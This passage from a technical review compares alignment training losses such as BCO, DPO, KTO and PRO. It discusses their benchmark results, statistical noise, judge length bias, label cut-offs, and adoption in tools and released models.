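Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when good and bad labels are equally reliable. A higher value may be better when the responses come from an older model, as logged responses do. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal et al. (2025) study REINFORCE, the basic method that raises the likelihood of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. In experiments on a simple choice problem and on language models doing reasoning tasks, they find that training on the policy's own fresh samples can safely use both positive and negative signals, while training on other samples benefits from emphasizing the positive ones. REINFORCE has no KL term like PMPO's, so this finding suggests but does not show that a higher $\alpha$ would help PMPO on older responses.

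*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar choice for prompts on which every attempt fails. Its formula would slightly lower the probability of all those attempts, but the paper skips such prompts and reports that doing so is simpler and works better.

By contrast, Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that negative feedback is structurally better than positive feedback, because prohibitions are finite and can be checked one by one. He cites several methods that use only negative signals and match or beat standard training. PMPO's derivation doesn't support so strong a claim. Good-only and bad-only training have the same target, but the bad-only form reaches it only because the reference model already contains the good behavior. Training also went badly wrong in tests by Guo and colleagues when nearly all the records were bad. Bad labels are most useful when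 the starting model is mostly competent and has identifiable bad behaviors, as is the case for many chat models and the stacking robot.

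## How the losses compare in experiments

Jung and colleagues ran the most direct test of BCO against DPO and KTO. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, Capybara and HelpSteer2, after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with answers from the dataset's test set. The reported win rates are averages over three random seeds.

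UltraFeedback and Capybara pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. On these datasets, the unshifted classifier loss beat supervised fine-tuning every time but did worse than DPO. KTO also beat fine-tuning and fell short of DPO in most settings. BCO roughly matched DPO. It did better for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, but Jung and colleagues describe the difference as not statistically significant. Since BCO and the unshifted loss differ only in $\delta$, the gap between them is better evidence for the reward shift than the error-term curves are.

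BCO had its best result on HelpSteer2, where it beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the small ones. This is surprising, because DPO was trained on which of two answers had the higher score, and BCO only on a good or bad label for each answer.

### Which benchmark gaps exceed the noise

Jung and colleagues also trained two models on HelpSteer2 that their developers had already aligned, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ran public benchmarks on them. One of these, Arena-Hard, measures how often a model's answers to difficult requests beat those of GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4. In the table, the ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds, and "tokens" is the average answer length on Arena-Hard:

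| Method | Llama: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama: Arena-Hard | Llama: tokens | Qwen: AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen: Arena-Hard | Qwen: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.90 | 26.86 | 830 | 31.43 | 47.73 | 776 |
| DPO | 25.99 ± 0.48 | 29.50 | 746 | 30.95 ± 1.28 | 47.82 | 772 |
| IPO | 30.31 ± 0.75 | 20.39 | 432 | 32.97 ± 1.47 | 50.18 | 636 |
| KTO | 23.42 ± 0.81 | 27.81 | 707 | 28.25 ± 0.68 | 47.76 | 775 |
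| NCA | 25.63 ± 0.18 | 29.64 | 728 | 30.24 ± 0.70 | 48.98 | 791 |
| BCO | 28.61 ± 0.21 | 31.37 | 762 | 30.54 ± 0.53 | 50.60 | 754 |

On AlpacaEval with Llama, BCO scores 2.6 points higher than DPO, a gap several times the spread between seeds. That spread doesn't include the error from the choice of test questions. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a score near 27 has a standard error of about 1.6 points from that choice alone. The error in the difference between two models is smaller when both answer the same questions, so BCO's lead is probably real, but it is less certain than it appears from the ± figures.

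The Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of about ±2 points. With Llama, BCO's leads over DPO (1.9 points) and NCA are within the noise, while its lead over KTO (3.6 points) is just outside it. With Qwen, no method's Arena-Hard score is clearly different from the starting model's, and on AlpacaEval every method except IPO scored below the starting model. On MT-bench, BCO and NCA tied at 8.32 with Llama, and BCO led with Qwen, at 8.59 against 8.40 for DPO and 8.30 for KTO.

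BCO beat KTO in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and it beat DPO in five. This consistency is more convincing than any single gap, although the six tests are correlated and so provide less evidence than six independent ones would.

### PRO against DPO, KTO and NCA

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, then trained it on UltraFeedback with each method at five values of $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.1, and reported each method's best results. PRO-P is the paired version of PRO, and PRO-B is the version for good-or-bad labels. ARC and GPQA are science questions, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions:

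| Test | Fine-tuning only | DPO | KTO | NCA | PRO-P | PRO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 8.69 | 18.36 | 17.39 | 17.21 | 20.21 | 20.46 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 4.29 | 19.80 | 14.60 | 13.43 | 19.56 | 21.48 |
| MT-bench | 4.87 | 5.52 | 5.98 | 6.03 | 6.06 | 6.06 |
| ARC | 51.54 | 61.77 | 55.38 | 58.62 | 61.26 | 59.81 |
| IFEval | 2.40 | 19.22 | 25.69 | 26.43 | 29.02 | 30.13 |
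| TruthfulQA | 42.23 | 43.45 | 41.00 | 42.35 | 43.81 | 42.72 |
| GPQA | 29.02 | 32.04 | 33.04 | 32.14 | 32.59 | 32.81 |
| Average rank | 6.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The average rank is a crude summary. It counts AlpacaEval twice, and if the uncorrected AlpacaEval score is left out, both versions of PRO have an average rank of 1.83. It also gives a 0.2-point gap on GPQA, where the five aligned models are within one point of each other, the same weight as an 11-point gap on IFEval. KTO's printed average rank of 3.9 seems to be a mistake, because the scores in the table give 4.0, level with NCA. Getting 3.9 would require ranking KTO above the fine-tuned model on TruthfulQA, where KTO scored lower.

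PRO-B's clearest advantage over DPO is on IFEval, where the gap is far larger than chance would produce on a test of 541 prompts. Its 2.1-point lead on AlpacaEval is harder to judge because the table doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds. Taking the best of five runs also inflates every method's score, especially for methods whose scores vary most between runs.

Neither team tested the other's method, so these results do not show whether BCO or PRO is better. Both teams tested DPO, KTO and NCA. DPO beat the other two on length-corrected AlpacaEval for all three models, and NCA beat the other two on MT-bench for all three, though often by less than the spread.

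### Answer length and model judges

In four of the settings, Jung and colleagues measured how many tokens the trained models wrote per answer:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-3B, Capybara | Qwen2.5-3B, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-3B, Capybara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCO | 333 | 417 | 337 | 398 |
| DPO | 326 | 387 | 325 | 375 |
| KTO | 298 | 323 | 317 | 345 |
| Unshifted loss | 283 | 324 | 310 | 331 |

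They note that answer length is roughly proportional to performance. BCO and DPO may have won because their answers were more thorough, or because the judge favored long answers. They told GPT-4o to ignore length, but also to reward depth and level of detail. Guo and colleagues told their judge to reward conciseness, and in their tests on Anthropic-HH, DPO produced long answers and lost to KTO and NCA. Part of the disagreement over whether DPO or KTO is better may therefore come from differences in the judges' instructions.

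Answer length can affect scores a lot. With Llama, IPO's answers were about half as long as the starting model's. It had the best score on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, and the worst on Arena-Hard, 6.5 points below the starting model. Length doesn't explain every result, though, because with Qwen, BCO had the highest Arena-Hard score while writing shorter answers than DPO, KTO or NCA.

A small experiment by Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, gives a further reason for caution about model judges. They aligned a Llama model in two ways and had both a language model and paid workers rate its answers to 30 prompts. On average, the language model rated both versions 0.47 points better than the fine-tuned model, while the workers rated one version 0.38 points better and the other 0.41 points worse. The experiment is weak evidence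 by itself because it used so few prompts and the workers agreed only weakly with each other, but none of the win rates that Jung and colleagues or Guo and colleagues report come from people.

### One β for every method

Jung and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for every method on UltraFeedback and Capybara. Guo and colleagues tuned $\beta$, and on Anthropic-HH the best value was 0.03 for KTO and 0.003 for PRO-B. If the best values differ by a factor of ten, using one value for every method favors some of them. It is unknown which way this biased the BCO comparison. Split pairs give the classifier loss a sharper target than DPO has at the same $\beta$, and KTO usually needs a higher learning rate than the one used.

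Tuning can also remove differences between methods. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately, none clearly beat DPO. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with, and in this literature each new method performs best in the paper that introduces it.

### How a score or a comparison becomes a thumbs-up

Few of the labels in these experiments were originally good-or-bad judgments. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, Guo and colleagues labeled the best of the four responses good and a random other one bad. The labels therefore depend on the other responses to the same prompt, so a response with a score of 8 can be labeled bad if the best one has a 9, and a response with a 5 is labeled good if the others are worse. Each prompt has exactly one good and one bad response, which is the easiest case for a single-response loss because the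 good and bad sets have identical prompts.

On HelpSteer2, a response counts as good only if it has the top score, 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, regardless of the other response's score. This rule turned 7,221 pairs into 14,442 records, of which 38.65% were good. When a pair has scores of 3 and 1, DPO trains the model to prefer the 3, while BCO trains it to avoid both. When the scores are 1 and 0, DPO trains the model to prefer the 1, which is still a poor answer. This difference might explain why BCO did better than DPO on this dataset, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

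Excluding tied pairs kept the comparison with DPO fair, but BCO could have used two answers that both scored 4 as two thumbs-up examples. The experiment therefore doesn't test the main practical advantage of learning from single responses, which is access to more data.

The choice of cut-off can reverse which answer the model learns to prefer. Suppose many people rate two answers to the same prompt. Answer A gets a 4 from 40% of them and a 1 from the rest. Answer B gets a 4 from 20%, a 3 from 70% and a 1 from 10%.

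| | Answer A | Answer B | Target policy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.2 | 3.0 | |
| Share rated good if only a 4 counts | 40% | 20% | favors A by a factor of 2.7 |
| Share rated good if a 3 or a 4 counts | 40% | 90% | favors B by a factor of 13.5 |

With the strict cut-off, the classifier learns to prefer the answer a few people love and most dislike. Setting $\beta=0.1$ increases the factor of 2.7 to about 18,000. B wins 63% of comparisons between one rating of each answer, excluding ties, so DPO would prefer B.

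*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn cut-offs from the data instead of choosing them. It trains reward models on graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and treats each grade as an interval on a line. The model learns the thresholds between the intervals. With only two grades there is one threshold, and the method becomes binary classification.

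One of their losses adds up a classifier loss for every threshold. Carried over to single responses scored from 0 to 4, it would be

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{4}-\log\sigma\big(\pm(r-\delta_k)\big)$$

with a plus sign if the score is at least $k$ and a minus sign otherwise. A response that scored 3 counts as good at the first three boundaries and bad at the fourth. BCO on HelpSteer2 keeps only the term for $k=4$, so it treats a 3 and a 0 alike. The full sum would use all the scores, but each $\delta_k$ would still be shared across prompts. Afsharrad and colleagues don't face this problem because the prompt constant cancels in their comparisons.

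They report that their models predict the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time, and that the method matches or beats older approaches with hand-set margins or weights. They also prove that, without regularization, the solutions are unbounded if the model sorts every training example correctly. Similarly, the classifier loss has no finite minimum when labels are certain.

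### Comparisons by other teams

In the personalization tests by Ma and colleagues, BCO beat KTO on all five writing tasks and both measures of word overlap, by 0.002 to 0.017. In the safety tests by Haldar and colleagues, BCO also beat KTO, and KTO beat DPO. Together with the results of Jung and colleagues, these findings make BCO's advantage over KTO the best-supported ranking among single-response methods.

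Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested ten preference losses on M3CoT, a set of reasoning problems with images. They ran each loss alone and with an added fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses, using the settings recommended in each method's paper. Almost all the losses beat fine-tuning. But models trained with DPO and its variants gained little or nothing from reasoning step by step unless the researchers added the fine-tuning loss. With it, DPO and BCO gave the best step-by-step results.

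They then combined the two into mixed preference optimization, which is unrelated to the MPO behind PMPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}+w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}}$$

The mixed loss has three terms. DPO teaches which of two responses is better, BCO teaches whether each is good, and the third term keeps the preferred responses likely. InternVL2-8B, an open model that handles images and text, was trained on about three million pairs. For most of these, a response was good if its final answer was correct. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, the model scored 56.8 with step-by-step reasoning before this training, 64.2 after fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, and 67.0 with the mixed loss. On M3CoT, the scores were 57.0, 67.8 and 79.2, but some of the training data came from M3CoT.

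The same recipe raised the 76-billion-parameter version's MathVista score from 67.5 to 70.9. This is useful evidence because most of this literature covers smaller models; Jung and colleagues and Guo and colleagues tested nothing above 8 billion parameters. However, the result supports the mixture and doesn't isolate the effect of BCO.

Code offers labels that are binary from the start, because a program passes its tests or fails them. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (August 2026) compares DPO, KTO and a version of KTO that also labels each function in a program. The paper reports pass rates on the hard part of BigCodeBench, which has 148 problems, so they convert to these counts:

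| Problems solved out of 148 | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 15 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |

KTO solves one more problem than DPO on two models and the same number on the third, which is effectively a tie. The headline gain of 11.5% from function labels on the smallest model also amounts to one problem, but it is probably real, because function labels beat plain KTO on this test and on LiveCodeBench across three seeds. The training set kept at most one passing and one failing program per problem, so even here most of the data was close to paired.

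The same work tested whether a language model could supply the labels. GPT-5.4 mini's labels matched the test results for 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. If passing and failing functions are equally common, about a third of the functions it labels bad are correct. Training on these labels gave worse results than training on the test outcomes.

Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give any feedback. To see whether users' behavior could substitute for it, they recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers who asked chatbots questions. Predictions of which of two answers a worker preferred were right 55% of the time when based on the text alone, and 64% of the time with the behavioral signals added.

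Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters with a variant of DPO. On a ten-point scale, the gain over fine-tuning was 0.12 points with the text-only predictor and 0.35 with a predictor that used mouse movements but not gaze. The most accurate predictor, which used both mouse movements and gaze, gave a gain of only 0.19. These data were again paired, but the workers also rated some single answers from 1 to 5. They have not yet analyzed those ratings, which are close to the data BCO and KTO need.

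### Which tools and models use these losses

The BCO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library is still experimental. Its defaults are a $\beta$ of 0.1, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and three passes through the data. Jung and colleagues used the same settings, so a developer who keeps the defaults gets the published recipe without further tuning. An option computes the reference model's log-likelihoods in advance, so that model doesn't take up memory during training.

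Released models use BCO mostly through the mixed loss. *InternVL3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then mixed preference optimization, in which BCO is the term for the quality of individual responses. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) uses the same three terms, guided by a separate reward model, to prepare a reasoning model for reinforcement learning. *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025) describes models for mobile devices, and applies the mixed loss to those that answer directly and reinforcement learning to those that reason first. As recently as June 2026, *RiverONE* (2026) applied the mixed loss to a specialist model for calibrating quantum computers.

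All four cases use BCO as one loss term alongside DPO, so the developers still needed paired data. OpenAI collects thumbs-up clicks on a large scale, but has described using them as one reward signal among several. None of these examples is a chat service trained directly on its users' clicks with a classifier loss, which is the use Jung and colleagues had in mind for BCO.
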